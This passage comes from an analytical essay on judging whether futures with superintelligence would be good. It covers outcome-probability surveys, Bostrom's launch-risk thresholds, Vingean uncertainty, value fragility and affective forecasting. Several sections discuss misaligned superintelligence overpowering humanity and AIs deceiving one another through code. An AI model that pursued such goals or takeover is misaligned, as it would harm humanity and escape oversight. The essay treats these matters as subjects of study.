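Most of these classes are defined by how good a future is, not by what happens in it, so they can include nearly any future, even one nobody has imagined. But this makes the probabilities harder to justify. To give weak utopia 68%, Soares needed some idea of what people without superintelligence would do with the stars. He expected that if groups could always leave and try new ways of living, they would eventually fill a great many star systems with worthwhile lives. Without this freedom, he thought they might get stuck in something much worse.

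The table gives no average values, and "weak utopia" covers an enormous range of outcomes. If a strong utopia is worth 100 and the average weak utopia is worth 80, the top two classes contribute about 68 to the expected value. If the average weak utopia is worth only 5, they contribute about 17. Soares thought that limiting ourselves to human intelligence would close off a huge fraction of the potential value, so the lower figure may be closer to what he had in mind.

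The 1% probability of a weak dystopia could also matter. If weak utopias are worth 5, an average weak dystopia would have to be worth about −1,250 to cancel the top two classes. That is more than twelve times as bad as a strong utopia is good, which is just outside MacAskill's range.

Soares ranked the four scenarios in the order listed above, with the superintelligence that has the wrong aims far below the rest. He expected it to leave a universe about as valuable as an empty one. He gave strong dystopia a probability below 0.5% in all four scenarios, so he mainly feared losing everything good, not vast suffering. He concluded that building superintelligence with anything like current methods would be a catastrophe, and that giving it up forever would be one too. The second conclusion rests partly on his guess, at odds of four to one, that aliens or an AI they had built would eventually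 overpower a humanity without superintelligence.

### What AI researchers expect

Surveys of researchers use a simpler set of five classes. In *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2016) surveyed about 550 people in 2012 and 2013, of whom 170 responded. Respondents had to assume that machines would one day carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person, and to divide 100% among the possible long-run effects on humanity. On average they gave 24% to "extremely good", 28% to "on balance good", 17% to "more or less neutral", 13% to "on balance bad" and 18% to "extremely bad" (existential catastrophe).

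Good outcomes are thus rated more likely than bad ones, by 52% to 31%, but respondents were not asked how good or bad they would be. If we count a neutral outcome as 0, the moderate ones as 1 and −1, and the extremes as 10 and −10, the expected value is 0.75. It turns negative once the extremely bad outcome is worse than about −14, so a modest difference in magnitude between the two extremes would reverse the judgment.

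*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger survey, conducted in October 2023, of 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI journals or conferences. Participants had to imagine machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people. The median probability was 10% for extremely good outcomes and 5% for extremely bad ones. In 2016, the medians were 20% and 5%.

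Grace and colleagues found that 68% of the participants thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones. But nearly half of these optimists also gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome, and 59% of the pessimists gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely good one. Many people on both sides therefore held beliefs that could support judging the future either better or worse overall, depending on how good or bad they thought the outcomes would be.

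The survey's "extremely bad" class fits the method poorly because it combines extinction with anything worse. On the earlier scale, extinction is 0 and a severe dystopia is −100. If one in a hundred of the extremely bad futures were such dystopias and the rest were extinctions, the class average would be −1, and if one in ten were, it would be −10. The participants did seem to be thinking mostly of extinction or a permanent loss of human power, since they gave similar probabilities when Grace and colleagues asked about those directly.

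Answers also vary greatly with who is asked. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), people who had chosen to attend a Harvard event on the subject put the probability of extinction or severe disempowerment at about 50% on average, before hearing the discussion. On a nearly identical question, the AI researchers had averaged 16%, with a median of 5%. Grace and colleagues also cite a 2022 study in which superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions, gave a median probability of 0.38% to extinction from AI by 2100. By contrast, three-quarters of the respondents in Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* put the probability of extremely bad outcomes above 10%.

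More recent surveys have asked people for an overall verdict instead. In Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), 57.5% of experts and 69.8% of superforecasters expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 42% of the public. These figures measure how many people hold a view, so we cannot use them as probabilities in the formula. Twenty years may also be too short to include most of what superintelligence would do. Answers about policy seem gloomier. Sandle's *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (2026) describes a survey in which more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping work on the most advanced systems. Someone could favour this and still expect AI to do more good than harm, if she thought going slower would improve the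 odds.

### Counting only people alive today

Bostrom got the 97% threshold by comparing 40 remaining years of life with 1,400, which is the category method with only two outcomes. He can put numbers on both outcomes because he counts only years of life for people who already exist.

That threshold assumes that a year of life in the distant future matters as much as next year. Many people care less about later years, and economists represent this with a discount rate. At a rate of 3% a year, the 40 years shrink to the equivalent of about 18 and the 1,400 to about 33. The highest acceptable risk then falls from 97% to about 44%. That risk would rise to about 72% if life after superintelligence were also twice as good as life now.

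Bostrom also asks when to launch, which is a more realistic question than whether to launch now or never. He compares humanity to a heart patient who could have a dangerous operation today or wait for a better surgeon, while the disease continues. Waiting helps if the operation is getting safer quickly enough. Without a discount rate, his assumptions imply that waiting another year is worthwhile roughly as long as

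the yearly fall in *x* > *m*₀(1 − *x*) − *m*₁,

where *x* is again the risk from launching, and *m*₀ and *m*₁ are the yearly risks of death before and after. The right-hand side is the price of waiting. People who die this year lose their chance of a very long life, and that chance is worth less when the launch is likely to fail.

Suppose the risk starts at 50%. If safety research cuts it by 90% a year, the best delay is under two years, because the danger soon becomes small. If research cuts it by 10% a year, the best delay is about nine years. If research cuts it by only 1% a year, people now alive do best by launching at once, since too many of them would die while waiting for a small improvement. Bostrom also finds that the best delay is longest at intermediate rates of progress. For many settings he favours moving quickly until the system is nearly ready, then pausing briefly before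 its full release, though he warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good.

Counting future generations can greatly lower the highest acceptable risk. If a successful launch is worth *v*, the baseline is worth *b*, and extinction is worth 0, that risk is 1 − *b*/*v*. For someone with 40 years left and 1,400 to gain, *b*/*v* is tiny, so a very high risk is acceptable. But if humanity could have a long and splendid future without launching now, perhaps by launching more safely in a century, *b* might be 97% of *v*, and a risk above 3% would be too high. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* similarly concludes that humanity could rationally accept a risk of about a few percent, while selfish people who want to survive should accept more.

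Even for people now alive, adding up years of life doesn't account for how those years are distributed. Bostrom's inequality gives the same result if *x* is the share of people who die instead of the chance that everyone does. Killing 97% of humanity so that the remaining 3% could live for 1,400 years would therefore count as an improvement, because 3% of 1,400 is 42, slightly more than 40. Most people would find this monstrous, though they might accept some risk that everyone shares.

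In a reply to critics, Bostrom suggests that his standard could be one part of a more complicated and plausible view, and he defends studying the parts one at a time. He agrees that people want things besides healthy years for themselves, such as happy lives for their children. He says that caring about one's children is a reason to wait longer, while caring about one's parents is a reason to hurry.

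## Predicting where the future ends up from what its makers want

Weighing outcome categories requires probabilities, and the surveyed groups disagree too much to supply them. We might do better by asking what the most powerful agents of the future will want. If they are likely to get it, we could predict the outcome without knowing what anyone will do along the way.

Yudkowsky (2008), in *Belief in Intelligence*, describes a friend driving you to the airport through a city you do not know. You cannot predict at each junction whether he will turn left, turn right or go straight on, but you are sure, even before you get into the car, that you will reach the airport. You would be just as sure if he lived across town and had to make different turns.

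What you know about your friend lets you predict where the journey will end, even though you can't predict the middle. Most predictions don't work like this. To find out where Mars will be in ten years, an astronomer starts with the planets' present positions and calculates forwards. Some problems have a shortcut. If a coin starts heads up and somebody turns it over once a minute, you can work out that it will be heads up after a hundred minutes without imagining every turn. But you can use the same shortcut to work out which face will be up after 37 minutes.

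You need to know that your driver wants you to catch your flight, can plan a route, and knows the city well enough to drive through it, but you don't need to know any of the streets yourself.

One reader of the essay objected that a pinball's path is also hard to follow, yet everyone knows the ball will end up in the hole at the bottom, and nobody concludes that gravity is intelligent. Others replied that we can predict this because the ball tends to roll downwards wherever it is. The ball stops if something blocks the hole, whereas your friend takes another road if the first one is blocked.

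Another reader compared the driver to a thermostat. We can predict that a thermostat will keep a room at 20°C without predicting when the heating will come on, which depends on the weather and how many people are in the room. This comparison seems right, and it makes the airport case less mysterious by showing that the result is steady because the actions change to suit the circumstances.

### Deep Blue and a random player

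In the same essay, Yudkowsky admits that he plays chess too badly to tell the former world champion Garry Kasparov from a lesser grandmaster by their moves. If he had to guess either player's next move, he would pick the best move he could find, so his guess would be the same for both. His belief that Kasparov is better affects only his prediction of who will win.

*Vingean uncertainty*, an article on the AI alignment reference site Arbital, compares Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer that beat Kasparov in 1997, with an imaginary player called RandomBlue. RandomBlue picks each move at random, using the probabilities you would assign to Deep Blue's possible moves. On any given turn you have the same expectations about both players' next move, but you expect Deep Blue to win the game and RandomBlue to lose it.

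You can assign the same probabilities to two chess players' moves and still expect one to play far better. Suppose there are 20 legal moves on each turn, only five of them avoid a losing position, and you cannot tell which five. A probability of 5% for each move is then a reasonable estimate for both players. RandomBlue, which picks moves at random, has a one-in-four chance of choosing a safe move and about a one-in-a-million chance of doing so ten times in a row. Deep Blue finds a safe move nearly every time because its choices depend on facts about chess that you don't know.

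The difference also affects how you should react to a surprise. When a move looks terrible, Deep Blue has probably found something you missed, whereas RandomBlue has probably blundered.

Vingean uncertainty means being unable to predict a more capable agent's moves but able to predict that it will reach its goal. It is named after Vinge, even though he said that things beyond the singularity were completely unknowable.

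Vingean uncertainty disappears when a task is simple enough. A person who plays noughts and crosses perfectly will not be surprised by another perfect player. In more complex settings, we might not recognize a good method even if we saw it. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* imagines showing a sketch of an air conditioner to somebody in the 11th century who wants to cool a house. She would understand bringing in cold water from the river. She would not know the physics that makes the air conditioner work, but she could easily tell that the room was cool.

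### From wanting to getting

We can now state the general inference:

1. An agent wants X.
2. The agent is able to bring X about.
3. Nothing stronger opposes it.
4. So X is likely.

How likely X is depends on how sure we are of the three premises. If we are 90% confident of each one, given those before it, the probability of X is at least 73%. If we are only 70% confident of each, it is at least 34%. These are minimums because X might also come about in some other way.

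*Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, an online supplement to the 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Soares, applies this reasoning to AI. They could not predict the moves of the chess program Stockfish 17, but could easily predict that it would beat them. They argue that as AIs become smarter, their actions become harder to predict and their success easier.

From this we can infer that a superintelligence would probably get the outcome it wants, but not what that outcome would be. Yudkowsky and Soares have separate reasons for expecting one that is fatal to us. Their argument also depends on the premise that a superintelligence could get what it wants, and the chess analogy makes that premise look safer than it is. Stockfish starts every game with the same pieces as its opponent and has a long record of winning. With only a king, it could not checkmate anyone. A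 superintelligence might start with very few resources, or humans might notice its plans early. A Lawfare review of their book lists whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity among the questions they have not settled.

Yudkowsky also warns against expecting too much from arguments like this. In *Disjunctions, Antipredictions, Etc*, he writes that some conclusions about the future seem forced to him, but these should be relatively rare because most aspects of the future are hard to predict.

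*Unpredictability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2019) may appear to reject the inference altogether. Yampolskiy argues that nobody can precisely and consistently predict the specific actions of a system more intelligent than any human, even if they know its final goals. If a person could predict all the system's decisions, she could make the same decisions herself. She would then be as intelligent as the system, which contradicts the assumption that it is more intelligent than any human.

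Yampolskiy's proof has a small gap. Someone who is not a grandmaster can predict Stockfish's next move by running a second copy of it under the same conditions. But the proof seems to hold for people who rely only on their own minds.

His conclusion is compatible with the inference, because his conclusion is about actions and the inference is about results. He agrees that we can usually predict the overall behaviour of an intelligent system without knowing the steps in between. By his account, the makers of Deep Blue knew that it would try to win, but not what it would play on each turn.

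Yampolskiy raises a difficulty with judging the future by its end state. There are endlessly many ways to reach any desirable state, and he thinks most are unsafe or have harmful side effects. A friend driving you to the airport may get you there on time but run over a cyclist on the way. If the final state lasts for billions of years, what happens before it may be a tiny part of the whole future, but it could be most of what matters for people alive during the transition.

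### Values as attractors

Bostrom's track hypothesis, from Hanson's 1998 discussion, extends the inference to the whole long-run future. Bostrom reasoned that people will create the first superintelligences, or become them, and so can influence the values those superintelligences have. Superintelligences would have the technology to make the world fit their values. To predict the long-run future, we would mainly need to know what the most influential people value when the first superintelligence appears.

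Bostrom thought there might be fairly few plausible candidates for the value that superintelligences would maximize. Each value defines an attractor, a state that the world tends towards from many starting points, as a marble released anywhere in a bowl comes to rest at the bottom. Here the attractor is the state containing as much of the chosen value as possible. Bostrom expected superintelligences to move the world towards that state as they colonized space, by rearranging the matter there.

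If he is right, we can sort futures by the values that govern them. Someone might use three outcome categories, giving a 50% probability to a world run for human happiness, 20% to one run for the glory of a nation or religion, and 30% to one run for something nobody intended.

But Bostrom warned that we could know which value would be maximized and still know little about the resulting world, because it may be hard to work out which physical arrangement maximizes that value. His example, a universe of maximal pleasure, might contain delighted people, or a vast number of simple minds that feel pleasure and do nothing else. The difference would matter to anyone who values more than pleasure.

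The hypothesis also assumes that a superintelligence will have its makers' values. Bostrom recognized that it could acquire unintended ones, and saw nothing implausible in a superintelligence devoted to making as many park benches as possible. In 1998 he thought this would require a serious mistake. Yudkowsky and Soares now think that current methods make such a mistake almost certain. They could still accept that the world would settle into an attractor, but if they are right, we could not predict which one by studying the people in charge.

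Few people want as much as possible of one thing. Most people want health, company, freedom, some excitement and a good deal of peace, and the most influential of them would have to bargain with each other. Even without accidents, the world might settle into a compromise that is nobody's ideal, and we would need to know the terms of the bargain to predict it.

### Agents without a stable goal

The inference also assumes that the agent consistently wants something. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) investigated whether AI models fail by steadily pursuing the wrong goal or by taking nonsensical actions that serve no goal. They measured how much a model's results varied by chance across attempts at the same task, and divided its errors into bias and variance. Bias is the consistent part of the error, as when a rifle's shots all land to the left of the target, and variance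 is the scatter among the shots. A model's "error-incoherence" is the fraction of its error that comes from variance.

Larger models showed more error-incoherence in some experiments and less in others. Hägele and colleagues conclude that making models larger is unlikely to eliminate it. They suggest that future AIs may sometimes cause something like industrial accidents, but are less likely to pursue a wrong goal consistently.

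If superintelligences were this incoherent, they would have no stable goal from which to predict the future. However, an agent can make scattered errors and still have a goal, just as a bad darts player aims for the bullseye with every throw. There is also some reason to expect the agents that determine the long-run future to be more coherent than average, since an agent that kept undoing its own work would be less likely to have a lasting effect.

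Even a stable goal could change later. Bostrom claimed in 1998 that a superintelligence would not change its most fundamental values. In *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), he was more cautious about human minds running on computers, noting that growth, learning and new mental abilities could change them in ways nobody predicted. One remedy he suggested is a "safety pact", in which you copy yourself before the change and give the copy the power to reverse it if the copy disapproves. Assadi, in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, adds that an AI need not age or die, and that people might be able to reset it to an earlier state if its goals drifted, advantages that human institutions have never had.

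### What no amount of skill can control

An agent with a perfectly stable goal may be unable to achieve it because some systems are chaotic, which means that tiny uncertainties about them grow exponentially. AI Impacts, a research group, illustrates the problem with an idealized pinball table that has no slope or friction. Three round disks, each 2 cm in radius, stand in a triangle with gaps of at least 5 cm between them. The player tries to launch the ball so that it bounces among the disks for as long as possible.

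Suppose we are slightly unsure of the ball's path. Because the disk is curved, a small sideways shift changes the angle at which the ball hits it, and the bounce doubles the change in angle. The possible paths then spread apart on the way to the next disk. If *R* is the radius of a disk and *L* is the gap, then after each bounce

new uncertainty ≥ (2*L*/*R*) × old uncertainty,

which works out at five times the old uncertainty. If we begin with an uncertainty the width of an atom, about 10⁻¹⁰ metres, 12 bounces increase it to 2.4 cm. That is more than the radius of a disk, so we can no longer say whether the ball will hit the next disk or miss it.

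Intelligence doesn't help much, because the rules are simple and the player already knows them. More precise equipment helps only a little. If a player who can place the ball to within a tenth of a millimetre became a million times more precise, she would reach the scale of an atom but gain only eight or nine bounces. Quantum mechanics limits any further gain, because fixing the ball's position more exactly makes its velocity less certain.

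The weather is a more practical example. In *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, Heninger and Johnson (2023) point out that after about ten days, detailed forecasts are worse than a guess based on the local climate. They suspect that some important aspects of human behaviour are unpredictable for similar reasons, which would make it harder for a superintelligence to manipulate people. The statistics of a chaotic system are sometimes predictable even when its details are not, as with climate and weather, but in some systems the statistics also change unpredictably.

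These limits rule out certain goals, since no agent could launch the ball once and be sure it would bounce a hundred times. But AI Impacts also explains that professional pinball players do well by catching the ball on a flipper, aiming it up a ramp that scores points and returns it to them, and keeping it out of the parts of the table where its motion is chaotic. Similarly, an agent that wants a dry wedding ten years from now can hire a hall, even though it cannot forecast the weather for that day.

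The idealized player also has to leave the ball alone after launching it, while most agents can correct their mistakes as they go. A reader's comment at Understanding AI quotes the writer Gwern's remark that the instability that makes a system hard to predict also makes control over it powerful. Small pushes have large effects, so an agent that keeps watching and pushing may need very little force. *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* concludes that the limits on prediction are real but do little in practice to restrict what AI could do. That seems right for broad aims like curing diseases or taking control of a planet, which an agent can pursue in many ways, but less convincing for an aim that depends on one unrepeatable event.

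### Futures that nobody chose

A more serious problem arises if many agents are powerful and none can overrule the rest. Even if each is competent and knows what it wants, together they may produce a world that none of them wants.

In *The Future of Human Evolution*, Bostrom describes two ways this could happen. In one, people upload their minds to computers, where they can copy themselves and exchange mental parts. An upload who needs arithmetic only for her accounts might rent an arithmetic module instead of keeping the skill herself. She might then hire modules for language, and eventually for decisions about her own life. More efficient competitors gradually replace those who insist on doing everything themselves. The result might be a rich and sophisticated society that Bostrom calls, in a sense, "uninhabited", because nobody in it is conscious.

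In the other scenario, the workers remain conscious, but competition eliminates humour, love, games, art and everything else that takes time from work. They spend their lives on drudgery, trying to improve the eighth decimal place of some measure of output.

Bostrom argues that competition could eliminate the enjoyment of jokes and music even though it produced creatures who enjoy them, because these pleasures were useful under particular conditions. Some may have developed as displays of fitness, like a peacock's tail, but a future employer wouldn't need such displays if it could inspect a mind directly. He also thinks that our present comfort depends on slow reproduction. Uploads could copy themselves almost instantly, perhaps doubling their numbers in days, and no economy could grow fast enough to keep their incomes above subsistence.

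Without claiming that either scenario will happen, Bostrom argues against the view that we can trust evolution to keep improving things because it has done so until now. We would observe the same successful past even if evolution had failed on nearly every other planet with life, because observers exist only where evolution has produced them.

Assadi calls this kind of outcome an "evolutionary future", in which competition takes the world in a direction almost nobody would have chosen. His historical example is the rise of farming. Farmers could feed more people from the same land than hunter-gatherers could, so they tended to win fights over territory. Hunter-gatherers had to leave, die or start farming. Early farmers were more malnourished and had more disease, yet after thousands of years nearly everyone lived by farming. Nobody could have predicted this by asking people beforehand what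 they wanted.

Somebody who asked which way of life would support the largest armies might have made a better prediction. Competition therefore gives us a reason to study what wins as well as what people want, but it doesn't make the future unpredictable or guarantee a bad one. Assadi leaves open how good an unchosen future would be, and farming eventually brought benefits such as dentistry.

Assadi suspects that our wealth and the speed of technological change have given us a temporary reprieve from competitive pressure. People today do many things that seem to make them less competitive, which might suggest that choice has become more important. Assadi mentions countries that restrict nuclear power more heavily than fossil fuels, although nuclear power is generally safer. But when technology changes every few decades, there isn't enough time for the most competitive practices to displace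 the others. There may be enough time if progress eventually stops.

### Coordination and a single dominant power

Assadi identifies three conditions that could prevent an evolutionary future: a world government, strong coordination among many powers, or a strong advantage for defence over attack. If he is right that nothing else could, the probability of an evolutionary future is at least

P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination) × P(no defensive advantage),

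where each probability assumes that the conditions before it have failed. With 60% for each, the minimum is about 22%. To bring it below 1%, someone equally confident in all three would have to be about 79% sure of each. The calculation leaves out futures in which humanity dies out or an uncontrolled AI takes over first, so anyone who thinks those likely should reduce the result accordingly.

Coordination can work without a ruler. In the 1970s, the fishers of Alanya in Turkey divided their waters into numbered spots and drew lots for them, then moved along one spot each day so everyone got a turn at the best spots. They enforced the system themselves. Countries also agreed to limit the chemicals that damage the ozone layer.

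Some writers expect advanced AIs to be far better at this, because they could show each other their code and prove that they will keep their promises. Assadi is not convinced, because the workings of a large neural network may be almost as obscure to the network as our brains are to us, and because code can deceive even when everyone can read it. In a 2015 programming contest, entrants had to write software that would appear to verify nuclear warheads honestly while secretly cheating. The winning program could identify an object with very little nuclear material as a real warhead.

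A community with a strong defence could ignore its competitors. Assadi suggests that remoteness once protected the hunter-gatherers of the Andaman Islands in this way, and that distance in space might do the same for future civilizations. The track hypothesis might then be true of each region separately, with different values governing different parts of the universe. We would have to judge the universe as a whole by adding up the value of its regions.

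Bostrom thinks that only a "singleton", a world order with a single decision-making power at the top, could control evolution. A country that taxed mindless efficiency to protect art and leisure would fall behind countries that did not. A singleton has no competitors, so it could impose the tax without falling behind. Competition might even produce a singleton, if the winning side in a conflict could bind its members to a permanent alliance, but he regards that as a damaging and risky way to create one.

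Bostrom's definition of a singleton is broad enough to include a democratic world government, a dictatorship, a superintelligent machine, or even a shared moral code that enforces itself. By definition, nothing stronger opposes a singleton, so its goals predict the future much better than those of one competitor among thousands. But it would also have no rivals who might correct its mistakes, and he warns that an oppressive singleton could be global and permanent.

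## If we get what we want, is the future better?

If powerful agents usually get their way, and they want what we want, it is tempting to conclude that the future will go well. The reasoning has four steps:

1. We want X.
2. With superintelligence, X is likely to ensue.
3. If we want X and X ensues, the outcome is desirable.
4. So a future with superintelligence is probably desirable, whatever its details.

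Pessimists can reason the same way in reverse:

1. We want to avoid Y.
2. With superintelligence, Y is likely to ensue.
3. If we want to avoid Y and Y ensues, the outcome is undesirable.
4. So a future with superintelligence is probably undesirable, whatever its details.

Both arguments are attractive because they require us to know only one thing about the future. The airport and chess examples somewhat support the second premise, at least for agents that want X and can bring it about. Most of the problems are with the third premise, even though it sounds too obvious to question.

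Even a sound version of the argument would not establish whether the future is better or worse with superintelligence, because X might also happen without it. That judgment requires the further premise that superintelligence makes X more likely, earlier or more complete.

### Two ways to read X

Let X be "no disease". The second premise then looks safe, partly because so many terrible futures would make it true. A superintelligence that cared about us would probably cure every disease it could, but one that killed us all would also end human disease, as would a government that kept everyone apart in sterile rooms. The third premise fails for the same reason, since we could get the end to disease that we wanted and hate the result.

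Now let X be everything we care about, including health, friends, freedom, things worth doing, and whatever else would turn out to matter. The third premise is then nearly true by definition, and could fail only if we cared about the wrong things. But the second premise is now that superintelligence would probably give us all of these things together, which is almost the same as the conclusion.

Imagine 100 equally likely futures with superintelligence. Disease is gone in 95 of them, and 50 of those 95 also contain everything else we care about. The other 50 futures are bad.

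| Reading of X | Chance of X | Chance of a desirable future, given X | Chance of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| No disease | 95% | 50 out of 95, or about 53% | 50% |
| Everything we care about | 50% | 100% | 50% |

Both readings give 50%, because describing X differently cannot change how many of the futures are good. The argument seems much stronger when someone combines the 95% from the first reading with the 100% from the second. A person makes this mistake when they say that everyone wants to be healthy, that superintelligence will make everyone healthy, and that it is good to get what you want.

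Short descriptions of our wants work well enough in ordinary life. A passenger who asks a taxi driver for the airport doesn't need to add that she wants to arrive alive, because the driver wants that too. So the third premise is fairly reliable when the agent satisfying a want shares the unstated ones.

The pessimist's argument has the same weakness, though sometimes to a lesser degree. Other gains might make up for humans losing control of their governments, but it is hard to think of any that could make up for everyone dying, unless other conscious beings took our place. One loss can be large enough to determine whether the future is better or worse, but one gain seldom is, so a short description of the future supports the pessimist's argument better than the optimist's.

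### A wish and nothing else

In *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, Yudkowsky (2007) imagines that you are in a wheelchair outside a burning building and your elderly mother is inside. You have an Outcome Pump, a device that keeps resetting time until a suitable outcome occurs. It has no mind and cannot understand English, so you show it a photograph of your mother and set it to favour futures in which she is farther from the centre of the building. The gas main then explodes and hurls her body far from the building, which meets the condition you set.

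If you forbid explosions, she might fall from an upstairs window and break her neck. You could forbid that too, but you would keep finding more outcomes to forbid. You would rather she came out unhurt than badly burned, and calm than terrified. You would accept the death of the family dog to save her, but not the death of a neighbour. Yudkowsky concludes that "there is no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality". He adds that human morality is finite, so a complete description must exist, but it would be very long.

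How badly the wish goes depends on how hard the device pushes. The pump changes the odds between two outcomes according to how often it lets each one stand:

new odds = old odds × (chance of keeping the first outcome / chance of keeping the second).

Suppose firefighters have a one-in-ten chance of carrying your mother out, and an explosion has a one-in-a-million chance of throwing her farther. The rescue starts out 100,000 times as likely as the explosion. If the pump keeps 1% of rescues and 99% of explosions, the rescue is still about 1,000 times as likely. But if it keeps only one rescue in 100 million and nearly every explosion, the explosion becomes about 1,000 times as likely as the rescue. A mild push still mostly selects ordinary ways of getting what you asked for, but as the push becomes extreme, it selects freakish ways that you never thought to rule out. So a superintelligence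 that pursued a short wish without limit would be far more dangerous than one that settled for a reasonable result.

Yudkowsky argues that a superintelligence might understand that you want your mother alive, but it would also have to want this itself, along with everything else you failed to mention. In 2024 he added a note to the essay rejecting some readers' interpretation that machines could never work out what people value.

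In *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, Muehlhauser and Helm (2012) apply the same test to whole moral theories. They imagine a genie that will enforce any consistent set of moral principles throughout the universe, exactly as stated. If you tell it to minimize human suffering, it painlessly kills everyone. If you tell it to maximize pleasure, it creates something like Bostrom's universe of simple minds that feel pleasure and do nothing else.

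Their genie is so literal that it has no common sense, so it is a poor model of current AI systems, which usually fill in the unspoken parts of a request sensibly. That shows these systems understand a good deal of what people want, but it is weaker evidence about what a much more powerful system would pursue.

### One missing value

A long description of what we want could still omit something important, and Yudkowsky (2009) argues in *Value is Fragile* that omitting a single value can make the whole future worthless. He imagines a mind that has nearly all our values but lacks our dislike of repetition, so it finds the best experience available and replays it until the end of time. Another mind feels as if it is making discoveries and helping friends, but it has discovered nothing and has no friends. In a third case, machines make real discoveries, but nobody is conscious to enjoy them.

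It may seem odd that one omission could do so much damage. Suppose the value of a future depends on health, *h*, and companionship, *c*, and each is useless without the other. We might write

value = √(*h* × *c*).

An agent has 100 units of effort to divide between health and one other good, and the future's value depends on both. An even split gives a value of 50. If the agent cares only about health but can move just 10 units from the even split, the result is 60 to 40 and the value drops only to 49. If it can move everything, the result is 100 to 0 and the value is 0. The agent has the same defect in both cases, but the defect ruins the future only when the agent has the power to move all the effort.

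The result also depends on the formula. If value were the average of *h* and *c*, a split of 100 to 0 would still be worth 50, so the omission would not reduce the value. Value is fragile only if having more of some things we care about cannot make up for losing others.

People disagree about which things these are. A hedonist, who thinks pleasure is the only good, would see nothing wrong with the endless repetition. On this view, if every replay feels as good as the first, a billion replays are a billion times as good. But the hedonist would agree that a universe without conscious beings is worthless, however many discoveries its machines make.

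Yudkowsky argues that an intelligent mind need not dislike repetition, even though that dislike evolved in humans for good reasons. An efficient agent would explore only until further searching was no longer worthwhile, then use the best option it had found over and over. He thinks humans keep wanting novelty for its own sake because of an accident of our evolution. His argument seems right about an agent in a stable world, though an agent with rivals might need to keep exploring. He admits that a full defence of fragility would draw on about three-quarters of what he had written for the blog *Overcoming Bias*, so the essay relies mainly on its examples.

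He does not think the future has to resemble the present. He says he would be happy with a galaxy of strange beings whose pleasures he couldn't share and whose aims he couldn't understand, as long as they had inherited enough of what matters. In *In Praise of Boredom*, another essay from 2009, he names sympathy, boredom and consciousness as the three most important qualities, though he calls any such list "a fool's errand". In his view, the future would lose most of its value if it lacked one of them, but aliens who evolved just these few might be our friends.

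If he is right, there could be a useful standard between "no disease" and a complete morality. We might judge a future fairly well by asking whether its inhabitants are conscious, care about each other and keep finding new things to do. This would be much easier than listing all our values, though the burning building example shows that a list can look complete when it isn't.

### Misjudging what will satisfy us

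A person who gets exactly what she wanted may still be disappointed. Wilson and Gilbert (2005), in *Affective Forecasting*, report that people often overestimate how strongly and for how long future events will affect their feelings. They call this the impact bias.

*Immune Neglect* (Gilbert, Pinel and colleagues, 1998) reports six studies with more than a thousand people. In one study, people who had never been through a break-up predicted how happy they would be two months after a break-up. Compared with reports from people whose relationships had ended, they overestimated how long the misery would last. People in the other studies made the same mistake about losing an election, failing to get a permanent university post and being turned down for a job.

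Gilbert and colleagues suggest that people have a "psychological immune system", a set of habits for explaining away bad news, and that they don't foresee how well it will work. This explains only mistakes about bad events. *Focalism* (Wilson, Wheatley and colleagues, 2000) proposes that people also think too much about the event and too little about everything else that will be going on, which would explain mistakes about good events too. College football fans overestimated how much a win or a loss would affect their happiness, but they overestimated less when the researchers first had them think about other parts of their lives.

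The evidence closest to "no disease" comes from medical patients. The Happier Lives Institute's review *Affective forecasting* (2022) describes kidney patients who expected a transplant to raise their quality of life by about 25 points out of 100. A year later, they rated the improvement at 15. A patient who had accepted a loss worth 20 points to get the transplant, such as moving far from her family, would have expected a net gain of 5 points but had a net loss of 5.

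In another study from the review, people on dialysis rated their mood at 0.7 on a scale from −2 to +2, while healthy people rated theirs at 0.8. The healthy people guessed their mood would be −0.4 if they were patients, and the patients guessed theirs would be 1.2 if they were healthy. Both groups greatly overestimated how much health affected mood. Kidney failure is still harmful, because people also want to live longer and to spend their days free of dialysis.

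We also can't always tell afterwards whether a wish was worth fulfilling. The transplant patients remembered their earlier quality of life as much worse than they had rated it at the time. People in a future without disease might likewise be partly wrong when they say that the change transformed their lives.

Levine, Lench and colleagues (2012) argue in *Accuracy and Artifact* that part of the bias comes from how researchers ask the question. Before the 2008 American presidential election, they asked students to imagine that Barack Obama or John McCain had won. Half predicted how happy they would feel in general, and half predicted how happy they would feel about the result. After the election, the researchers asked about one or the other again, and analysed answers from the 394 students who had preferred one of the candidates.

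The students accurately predicted how they would feel about the result. They overestimated its effect only when they predicted their general happiness and later reported it without any mention of the election. In further studies, most people took the general question to mean how they would feel while thinking about the event. Clarifying the question reduced the error.

Wilson and Gilbert replied in 2013 that the bias was "alive and well", and criticized Levine's team's statistical review. The team responded with *Like Schrödinger’s Cat, the Impact Bias Is Both Dead and Alive*, in which they reanalysed the data as Wilson and Gilbert recommended and found the same pattern. Other findings are mixed too. Doré and colleagues (2016) found that people could predict their later feelings about the September 11 attacks quite accurately. *Discrete and dimensional approaches to affective forecasting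 errors* (2024) notes that people sometimes also underestimate their future emotions.

People generally seem good at predicting whether an event will make them feel better or worse, but less good at predicting how much it will change their lives overall. The third premise therefore holds when getting X involves no loss. When X comes with a serious loss, whether the future is better depends on the size of the gain, which people are most likely to misjudge.

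The same research weakens the pessimist's argument. If people adapt to dialysis better than they expect, they might also adapt better than they expect to having less power over their own governments. But the Happier Lives Institute argues that chronic pain and mental illness are hard to get used to, because they keep drawing people's attention. So ending depression might improve the future more than most people would guess.

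### Wants that change to fit

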